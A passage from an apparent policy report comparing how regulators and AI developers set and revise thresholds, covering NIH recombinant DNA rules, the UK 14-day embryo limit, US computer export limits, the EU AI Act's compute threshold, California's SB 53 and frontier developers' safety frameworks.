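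Critics disputed how much this proved. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon questioned in *Nature* in 1979 whether the recent experiments had covered all the risks. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists at Falmouth and other meetings had mostly asked whether K-12 could start an epidemic, and had paid less attention to the risk to laboratory workers or the chance that K-12 would pass its new genes to hardier bacteria. Wright also stressed that biologists and companies wanted fewer restrictions. This is a fair criticism of the 1979 revision, which NIH issued before Rowe and Martin had published their results, but it has less force against the 1980 revision of the rules for K-12.

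As NIH relaxed its rules overall, it both tightened and loosened the 10-litre limit. In the 1979 revision, it extended the limit to all cultures with recombinant DNA, except those whose DNA scientists had thoroughly analysed and found nothing harmful in. By 1980 NIH had let the drug company Eli Lilly exceed 10 litres to make human insulin, and had published containment advice for large tanks. American regulators approved the insulin for sale in 1982.

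NIH has kept the threshold at 10 litres for almost fifty years, but it no longer prohibits researchers from exceeding it. Under the April 2024 edition of the guidelines, they need approval from their institution's safety committee before they grow more than that amount.

### Whether harm followed

No known outbreak has come from the laboratory work that NIH freed from restrictions. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists had carried out countless experiments since Asilomar without a reported incident. Most of these experiments used well-understood organisms, and a minor infection in a laboratory worker might never have been noticed or reported, so the record is much stronger evidence against large disasters than against small accidents.

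The one disputed case in industrial production dates from 1989, when more than 1,500 Americans fell ill, and at least 37 died, after taking the food supplement L-tryptophan. Investigators traced most cases to a Japanese manufacturer that had recently switched to a new genetically modified bacterium and had also reduced a purification step. They found contaminants in the product but could not establish whether the modification had contributed. Because the company was working in Japan, even a clear answer would be weak evidence about the American guidelines.

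In 2001 Australian scientists reported that adding one gene to mousepox, a virus related to smallpox, enabled it to kill some mice vaccinated against it. Nobody was hurt, but the result limits what regulators can infer from the safety evidence of the 1970s, because that evidence concerned a weakened bacterium, while the Australians had altered a virus that was already dangerous.

### Why the 14-day limit lasted

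For its first 26 years in British law, the 14-day limit lasted mainly because nobody could culture embryos long enough to reach it, so scientists had nothing to gain from opposing it. Proposals to lengthen it multiplied as soon as it began to constrain research. Parliament had relaxed the storage limit in the same Act once many people had run into it. The 14-day limit's long stability is therefore weak evidence that a fixed limit can resist pressure, since it faced hardly any for most of that time.

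The ten years since 2016 are more informative. Legislators in Britain and the Netherlands kept their statutory limits despite advice from official bodies to change them, while the stem cell society dropped its own prohibition within five years. This suggests that putting the limit in statute helped preserve it. A minister who wants to amend the statute has to find parliamentary time for a subject that divides every party, and can easily put it off. But the comparison covers few cases, and the rules differed in who could change them as well as in legal form. The limit restrains the society's own members, so they might have relaxed a rule in any legal form if the decision were theirs.

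The case that public trust produced this result is weaker. People who know little about a law can hardly have done much to support it deliberately, although they may trust the regulator behind it. Trust could also have had an indirect effect, if politicians left the limit alone because they expected a backlash. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has reversed the usual argument about trust. In 2026 it urged the government to amend the Act's rules on embryo models to *maintain* public trust, because scientists were outpacing a law whose drafters had not foreseen such models.

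No country has moved to 28 days, so none of this tests whether that move would lead to a still longer limit. The arguments made for any second extension would help to show whether it had. If a legislature went to 42 days because research between days 14 and 28 had prevented miscarriages, and because donated tissue could not answer the next question, it would be acting on what it had learned. If its members argued mainly that 28 days had caused no outcry, Lahl's prediction would look much more plausible.

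### Slippery slope or learning

The DNA guidelines did change repeatedly, which makes them the more useful test. A series of relaxations alone cannot show a slippery slope, because officials who find that a danger is smaller than they feared should also relax their rules several times. The two explanations predict different responses to an experiment that reveals a new danger. NIH should have tightened the rules if it was learning, whereas on a slippery slope each relaxation should have made tightening harder, and officials would have explained the result away.

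If the mice in the polyoma experiment had fallen ill, NIH would have had to choose between its own evidence and the laboratories that wanted fewer restrictions. The mice stayed healthy, so this early test didn't show what NIH would have done. After three decades of looser rules, however, NIH could still tighten them where new evidence called for it. In 2011 and 2012, news spread that two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, and in 2013 NIH added stricter containment for such viruses to its guidelines.

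The relaxation also stopped short of removing all compulsory rules. In 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. NIH's advisory committee at first supported the idea but rejected it in 1982, after public comments, and chose simpler rules that stayed compulsory for federally funded laboratories. NIH also kept strict containment for dangerous pathogens, which the research on K-12 had not shown to be safe. Both facts suggest that NIH relaxed the rules because it had learned more about the risks, rather than because it was sliding towards having no rules.

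Someone who had mainly objected to releasing modified organisms would judge the same history differently. NIH prohibited all releases in 1976, added a procedure for exceptions when it next revised its rules in 1978, and in 1983 approved a field trial of bacteria modified to protect crops from frost. After a lawsuit delayed the work, scientists sprayed a version of the bacteria on a strawberry plot in California in 1987. The early relaxations relied on studies of weakened E. coli in mice. Those studies are almost irrelevant to a different species on strawberry plants, so they cannot justify this later relaxation. Officials reviewed the field trial separately, and no known harm resulted, but an opponent of releases would have been right in 1978 to fear that the exceptions procedure made them more likely.

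The recombinant DNA rules therefore changed mostly as people learned more about laboratory work with E. coli, though at least one change fits Volokh's definition of a slippery slope. This record does not fully support either side of the argument over thresholds. Officials can relax a rule several times without abandoning it, but a new procedure for exceptions may later be used for purposes that its original supporters never had in mind.

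How much officials can learn about a limit depends on what happens to people who exceed it. NIH's rules let Rowe and Martin carry out a feared experiment inside a sealed facility, and their results then guided the next revision. British law has no equivalent for embryos. To show what could be learned on day 15, a scientist would have to break the law, so Parliament will have no results from human embryos beyond the limit when it decides whether to extend it. Many opponents of an extension approve of this, because they consider growing the embryo for longer wrong whatever the experiment might find.

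Existing compute thresholds are closer to the DNA rules in this respect. A developer may train a model above 10^25 or 10^26 operations if it accepts extra duties, and the tests it carries out give regulators evidence about whether the threshold is in the right place. Scher and colleagues' proposed ban above 10^24 would work more like the embryo limit, because nobody could lawfully train a larger model, even under supervision, to find out whether it was dangerous. Their treaty could license a few supervised training runs above the limit to gather this evidence, but that would create an exceptions procedure with the same risk of wider use that NIH's had.

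## Whether governments revise thresholds in time

NIH revised its DNA guidelines three times in six years. It could wait for evidence because the experiments changed little while officials deliberated. A computing threshold becomes less accurate during such a wait, so scheduled revision helps only if governments change the number soon enough.

Somebody with the necessary power can revise an outdated threshold by changing the value, the date or the quantity measured while keeping the rule. A government can also repeal the whole rule, including the threshold. A threshold is neglected if its value stays the same because nobody has examined it and reached a decision. A regulator that studies a threshold and publishes its reasons for keeping it is not neglecting it, even though the number does not change.

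### American limits on computer exports

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the limit the United States placed on exports of powerful computers, which foreign armed forces could use to design weapons or simulate nuclear explosions. Officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Speed was an imperfect proxy for danger because nuclear simulations also need data from real tests. The same computer was therefore more dangerous in the few countries that had such data.

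*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, starts its account of the limit in 1992, when the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. American allies could buy almost any computer, while exports to Iran, North Korea and a few others were practically impossible. Auditors told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in May 2000 that a third tier, between these extremes, had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Until August 2000 the government set a lower limit for military buyers in this tier than for civilian ones. The table gives the general limit up to 1994 and the third-tier limits after that.

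| Date | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Time since previous change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | About 2 years |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 | About 2 years |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | 42 months |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 6 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 5 months |
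| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 12 months |
| April 2006 | New measure | New measure | 51 months |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted seven revisions from 1993 to January 2002 that together raised the limit almost a thousandfold (*Export Controls*, 2002).

The government changed the measure itself on 24 April 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long. The United States had agreed on it in December 2005 with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum where governments coordinate export controls.

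American officials adopted the new formula within about four months of that agreement, but they had known for more than ten years that the old one was weak. In 1995 a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls. The government then changed the value six times before it changed the measure, which shows that officials can revise a number regularly without asking whether they are measuring the right thing.

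### The six-month wait and the desktop computers of 1999

Congress tightened the rules in the defence act for fiscal 1998, after American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military institute. The act added a procedure for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS going to a third-tier country, even if the buyer was a civilian:

1. The exporter notified the Commerce Department before the sale.
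2. The departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy had ten days to object.
3. If any of them objected, the exporter needed a licence.
4. After delivery, American officials had to check where the computer was and what it was doing.

The President could raise the 2,000 threshold, but a new value took effect only six months after he justified it to Congress in writing. President Clinton notified Congress on 26 July 1999 that he wanted to raise it to 6,500, so the old threshold stayed in force until early 2000.

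On 31 August 1999, about five weeks into the wait, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Apple used this in an advertisement that showed the machine surrounded by tanks. The government had not banned its export, and civilian buyers in China or India could still get one without a licence if nobody objected within ten days. But officials now had to apply a procedure they had written for supercomputers to a machine sold in ordinary shops. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have exceeded even the civilian licence limit of 1996.

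Outdated values also wasted inspectors' time. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official testified that about 700 checks on exported computers were overdue, and that some of these computers were no longer advanced enough to be controlled. Meanwhile, Chinese authorities were refusing inspectors access to more advanced ones.

The six-month wait caused only a small part of the delay. If computer speeds doubled every 18 months, a common rule of thumb for the period, they would have grown by a factor of

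2^(6/18) ≈ 1.26

during the wait, or about 26%. The administration had already let three and a half years pass before it asked for a change. Congress cut a notice period to 60 days in October 2000, and the next two rounds of changes took about two months to come fully into force. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001*, for example, has changes for exporters starting on 20 March. The President could change the licence limit itself more quickly. GAO noted in December 2000 that the limit of 28,000 MTOPS had taken effect immediately.

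### Revisions compared with computer speeds

From January 1996 to January 2002 the government changed the licence limit five times in 72 months, or once every 14.4 months on average. That sounds frequent enough for a technology that doubled its speed every 18 months. But the average hides a gap of 42 months followed by four changes in two and a half years. Suppose that the civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS was right in January 1996 and that speeds doubled every 18 months. To keep pace, the limit would have had to be

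7,000 × 2^(42/18) ≈ 35,000 MTOPS in July 1999

7,000 × 2^(72/18) = 112,000 MTOPS in January 2002.

The actual limits were 12,300 in 1999 and 190,000 in 2002, so the first was nearly three times too low and the second about 70% too high. If speeds doubled only every two years, the limits needed would have been about 24,000 and 56,000, which still makes the first limit too low and the second too high. Between those years the limit rose more than 15-fold, while speeds grew about threefold on the faster assumption.

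Officials left the limit unchanged for so long that it obstructed trade in ordinary products, and then they overcorrected. Supporters of revision hope for steadier changes than this. The calculation also assumes that the 1996 value was correct, which is doubtful. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the government had based that value on the Stanford study, which lacked evidence for its claim that exports of powerful computers could no longer be controlled.

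### The evidence for each new limit

The 1998 defence act also required the President to support each change with an analysis of how widely foreign companies sold computers between the old and new limits, what military uses these computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. A related law required GAO to assess the result. As written, these requirements are close to the planned adaptation that McCray and colleagues recommend, with a new review of the evidence and an independent check.

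In practice, the administration supplied mainly the first kind. In its report for the 2002 change, it predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, running at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early that year. It named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted them and found that, as of May 2002, only Unisys was making such a server. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one.

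An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had requested a higher limit. Commerce Department officials said they had not formally studied foreign supply because industry had already made its case informally. The administration also argued that powerful computers would be of little use to countries without experience applying them to weapons, but it did not discuss China and Russia, which had that experience. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) had criticized the previous increase, to 85,000, on similar grounds.

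The State Department replied that the shortcomings did not matter much, because buyers could get the same power by linking smaller computers into a cluster. But the Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster was not equivalent to a single powerful machine. If the State Department was right, that was a reason to end the controls altogether, since a limit of 190,000 MTOPS would be no more effective than one of 85,000.

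President Clinton had already called for an end to the controls in January 2001, saying that there was no meaningful measure. The defence act obliged him to keep them, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing its requirements. A president who considered the controls pointless could still achieve much of what a repeal would by repeatedly raising the limit until it affected hardly anyone. This may explain why the limit rose faster than computer speeds after 1999.

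Congress enforced its waiting periods better than its demand for analysis. Anyone can count the days between a report and a new limit, but judging whether a justification is adequate takes expertise, and GAO could not block a change when it found the justification inadequate. A review clause for AI thresholds would have the same weakness if it required officials to consider the evidence but let the new value take effect even if they hadn't.

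### The EU's 10^25 threshold since 2025

European negotiators chose 10^25 operations in December 2023, and the number has not changed since. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher value to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting a model's classification. But anyone who wants the threshold to cover a fixed level of capability would lower it, so the Commission could not satisfy everyone by changing the number. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law.

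In early 2026, an internal Commission note set out the AI Act measures the Commission would work on that year. The headline of the LexisNexis report lists a review of the compute threshold among them, but puts the criteria for systemic risk among the "de-prioritised" items. If that refers to the Annex XIII criteria for judging individual models, the Commission chose to work on the threshold before the main alternative to it. It was unclear whether the de-prioritised items would have to wait until 2027. In April, Bertuzzi found that experts and governments were still urging an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

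In June the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts, whose work includes classifying models, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, had co-proposed 10^26 in 2023 as the level above which governments might prohibit development. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office gained the power to run evaluations, order corrections and impose fines on 2 August. A provider whose model is only slightly above 10^25 can now be fined for neglecting duties that legislators designed for the most advanced models.

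Member state representatives on the AI Board met on 18 November, and the Commission presented a review of recent technical developments. Uuk's (2026) account of the meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* mentions no decision on the threshold, and no delegated act changing it was known to have appeared by early December.

If the Commission adopted one in mid-December 2026, the Parliament and the Council would still have three months to object. The new value could apply from March 2027 at the earliest, 39 months after the negotiators chose the old one. That is slightly less than the 42 months for which the Clinton administration left its computer limits alone. But computer speeds grew about fivefold in that time, whereas the compute of the largest AI training runs would grow by a factor of

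5^(39/12) ≈ 187

at the yearly rate that Epoch AI estimates. Growth may have slowed since 2025, but even at half the yearly rate the factor would be about 20.

The Commission could give good reasons for keeping the 10^25 threshold through 2026. Companies had spent a year preparing for enforcement with that number in mind, and a new one just before August 2026 would have upset their plans. In the meantime, a provider with an unremarkable model can ask for an exemption. The delay may also have done little harm so far, because the Commission's questions about recent safety incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models would probably be above any threshold under discussion. But the Commission is not known to have published a decision that relies on these reasons, and until it does, the delay is most accurately described as neglect. It is a milder case than one nobody is looking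 at, since a review is on the Commission's list of priorities.

### The postponement of the high-risk rules

During the same period, EU legislators showed they could change the Act quickly. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen explaining that companies first needed standards and guidelines on how to comply.

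The change then went through the full legislative procedure. The Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved it on 29 June (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
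| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the legislators' explanation. Technical standards, national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products were all late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The explanation does not address whether the systems had turned out to be less dangerous.

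The Commission can change the compute threshold by a simpler procedure, yet legislators moved the high-risk dates first, probably because inaction would have had immediate consequences. Without an amendment, thousands of companies would have become subject on 2 August to rules they did not know how to follow. Leaving the 10^25 threshold unchanged has no such effect on any particular day. This suggests that governments meet deadlines when missing them has consequences, which gives some support to scheduled revision and to the idea that an AI threshold should change by default unless officials complete their review.

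Deadlines do not improve the evidence, however. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Soares that all but one of the 11 or 12 participants in one Commission consultation on AI policy came from industry. Vranken campaigns against corporate lobbying, so he has an interest in choosing a bad example. Still, his complaint resembles GAO's finding that American officials had relied on computer manufacturers for market forecasts.

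The postponement was a revision that legislators made in time. They needed it because other parts of the system had fallen behind, and they could be in the same position in late 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that legislators chose fixed dates instead of tying the rules to the publication of standards. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between another delay and rules that few companies know how to follow.

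### Why earlier systems can stay outside the rules

Postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems may, unlike most delays, have some permanent effect, because Article 111 exempts systems already on the market or in use when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 even without such a change.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave Soares the example of hiring software. A product that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 may remain outside the Act indefinitely if its maker never alters it substantially. Under the original timetable, the product would have had to appear before 2 August 2026 to qualify. If companies release 300 new high-risk systems a year (an invented figure), the 16-month delay exempts another

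300 × 16/12 = 400 systems.

According to Legal 500, the recitals say that officials should judge this by type and model. A company that sold its first copy in November 2027 could therefore apparently keep selling identical copies for years.

Software changes often, so many of these systems will probably lose their exemption, though that depends on what officials judge to be a significant change. The rule also gives companies a reason to postpone major improvements, including ones that would make a product safer or fairer. A regulator that revises a compute threshold should therefore decide at the same time what happens to models already in use. The AI Act does this better for general-purpose models, giving those already on the market in August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendment did not defer the duties for general-purpose models.

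### The end of the federal thresholds in the United States

The American government has had two compute thresholds for AI models and no longer has either. The first was the 10^26 reporting threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules that kept the same value, but it had not finished them when President Trump revoked the Order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. Grok-3, the first model with a public estimate above 10^26, came out that February, so the government dropped the threshold before it could learn much from it.

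The second threshold was part of the AI Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department published in the Biden administration's last week. The rule limited exports of advanced chips to most countries. It would also have required a licence to export a model's weights if the developer had not published them and training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the department announced that it was rescinding the rule, arguing that it would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries.

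The new administration repealed both thresholds because it objected to the policies. It did not claim that 10^25 or 10^27 should have been a different number, so a review clause would not have saved either threshold, even with perfect evidence about the right value. The legal form of the rule mattered more. A president can cancel an executive order in a day, and an agency can withdraw its own regulation. The computer export controls survived a president's opposition because Congress had written them into a statute, although their limits then rose very quickly.

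The same administration has tried to weaken the state laws that still contain a 10^26 threshold. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and linked some federal funding to states' policies, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*. The order also called for a national law that would override many state laws, which only Congress can pass. Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Congress may therefore be less likely to override the state thresholds, but that would not keep them up to date.

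### California's first review

California's SB 53 is the first test of a recurring review clause for an AI threshold. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which contain the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. No recommendations were known to have appeared by early December 2026.

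Under the law, the department should prefer definitions that are simple to use, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law applies to them. These criteria are nearly the same as the questions Bommasani and colleagues recommended asking about any threshold. The department must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, but the federal ones no longer exist. That leaves the EU's 10^25 as the only official comparison, and the Commission has yet to review it in public.

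All three preferences favour training compute over tests of capability, but they give little guidance on whether a threshold of 10^26 identifies the dangerous models. The department could address that question under its general duty to make the definitions reflect technological developments, and it will have about a year of developers' transparency reports to draw on. A recommendation based only on clarity and convenience would satisfy much of the law without answering this question, which is the most important one.

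Even a good recommendation would take time to have any effect, because the department can only advise. A bill that the legislature passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, more than four years after the executive order from which SB 1047's drafters copied the threshold. An urgency bill would take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. If legislators ignore the recommendation, the threshold stays at 10^26 and the review starts again the following year.

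## What happens when AI developers revise their own thresholds

An AI developer can change its own thresholds by publishing a new document, whereas California's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature. Most capability thresholds in use today come from developers' frontier safety frameworks. Three of the oldest are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024). All three companies have since rewritten theirs, and Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by July 2026.

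At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect and logging what has changed. No regulator has to approve the changes. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their reasons within 30 days of a material change to their framework, but it lets them weaken the framework as well as strengthen it.

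Some companies also keep a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation and included internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic similarly separates its legal document from its voluntary commitments. So a company can probably weaken its voluntary commitments without changing the document that regulators check.

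### How often developers test their models

A capability threshold works only if the developer tests a model before it crosses the threshold. The first versions of all three frameworks set the interval between tests in effective compute. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the interval at a twofold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a maximum interval of three months, to catch improvements made after a model's main training.

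How long these intervals last depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, an increase by a factor of m takes

12 × ln(m) / ln(g) months.

Anthropic gives an example in which compute and methods each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow by two years' worth in one year, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

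| Developer | Increase that required a test | Time at 9 times a year | Time at 81 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 times | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Anthropic | 4 times | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

At the slower pace, Anthropic's three-month limit would have forced a test long before the fourfold increase did. The company missed this limit in 2024, finishing a round of tests three days late. It disclosed the lapse on the page where it records changes to the policy, and then extended the limit to six months. It explained that testing every three months had made its teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. This is a reasonable concern, since a hurried test can miss what a model can do. But a three-day delay is weak evidence for doubling the interval, and Anthropic could have kept the old limit and added a short grace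 period.

Anthropic also dropped a requirement that its tests leave a sixfold safety margin. The margin was meant to ensure that a model that passed one round of tests could not reach a dangerous level before the next. The company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, and said nobody yet knew how to predict such margins with confidence.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all dropped their original compute intervals for testing. Google DeepMind removed its numbers in February 2025 and committed to testing periodically, and more often if progress speeds up. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the twofold rule and tied its tests to planned releases and to internal systems that substantially advance the frontier. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must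 also publish an analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

If progress reached 81-fold a year, effective compute could grow ninefold in the six months between two of Anthropic's risk reports, more than twice the increase that once required a test. The extra analyses should cover many of the models in between, but they depend on the company's view of what is significant. An outsider would find it much harder to show that Anthropic had misjudged this than to establish that it was three days late in 2024.

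### Changes to the capability thresholds

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons has kept much the same wording since 2024. It covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. In March 2025 the company added a higher threshold, for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026 it rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. A model now crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

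The new wording is more specific, but not clearly stricter or looser. A model that made a state programme's existing scientists twice as productive might have crossed the 2025 threshold without replacing any leading specialist. A model that replaced a leading specialist for a private team might have crossed only the new threshold.

The threshold for AI research has changed more often. Since 2024 Anthropic has looked for a "dramatic acceleration", which it originally defined as two years of average progress within one year. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35 times a year between 2018 and 2024, so doubling the pace meant growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times, in a single year. The present version gives no fixed total. It requires progress in overall capability to be twice as fast as both

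- the rate the company would expect if AI contributed little to the research;
- the fastest rate it has observed without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

AI must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if progress continues at this rate.

In July 2026 Anthropic added that progress at a steady or slowing pace would not count toward the threshold, even if it was far faster than it would have been without AI. Suppose that researchers made as much progress this year as last year, but would have made only half as much without AI. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI but no faster than last year, so the model would stay below the threshold. Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

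OpenAI began with four levels of risk, from Low to Critical, in each of four areas: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced these to two levels, High and Critical, in three areas. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high.

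OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The company argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the original Critical level described a model able to persuade "almost anyone" to act on a belief. Five months later Google DeepMind, with access to similar research, did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

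The table includes the main changes to intervals, thresholds and their safeguards. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of protections that Anthropic applies to its more dangerous models.

| Date | Developer | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Time limit between tests extended from three months to six | Looser | Frequent rounds left less time for thorough tests |
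| October 2024 | Anthropic | Ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads to more testing, not automatically to ASL-3 | Looser | At the level first chosen, the ability did not require ASL-3 |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | New threshold for speeding up AI research | Tighter | Progress might outpace the company's ability to assess risks |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Sixfold and three-month intervals removed | Looser | Testing can become more frequent if progress speeds up |
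| March 2025 | Anthropic | New weapons threshold for help to state programmes | Tighter | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Twofold interval replaced by tests tied to releases and major advances | Not comparable | Automated tests can keep up with frequent improvements |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Four levels reduced to High and Critical | Not comparable | To focus on the most important risks |
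| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion removed | Looser | Outside the definition of severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | The few employees able to steal a model add little to the risk |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Tighter | Models might change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Fixed testing intervals replaced by regular risk reports | Not comparable | To assess overall risk as well as capability |
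| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pledge to pause made conditional on competitors | Looser | A lone pause could let less careful companies set the pace |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Threshold for novel weapons rewritten around scarce expertise | Not comparable | To match the threat more closely |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Steady or slowing progress ruled out as a "dramatic acceleration" | Looser | To capture the start of rapid self-improvement |

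Seven of the 14 changes are looser and three are tighter. Each tighter change adds a new threshold, and no company lowered an existing one so that it would apply sooner. A new threshold does little to constrain a developer while its models are still well below it. Some of the looser changes also did little to reduce safety. For example, one changed Anthropic's original test for self-copying, which was a placeholder chosen before the company understood the danger well.

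### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that each level of capability had a matching set of safeguards, and that Anthropic would pause if it could not put the next set in place in time.

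Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and ended the unconditional pledge. The company now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, Anthropic sets out what it will do in three situations, and uses "highly capable" to describe a model that crosses the AI research threshold.

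- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures. Anthropic will match their overall protection and will delay until it does.
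- One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is probably the case now. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. The remaining duty to pause therefore applies mainly when Anthropic would lose little by pausing, because it has no close rival or because its rivals are equally careful.

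Anthropic's main reason for the change is that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does. It argued that if it stopped development while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of required safeguards for future models too rigid, because nobody could say in advance which ones would work.

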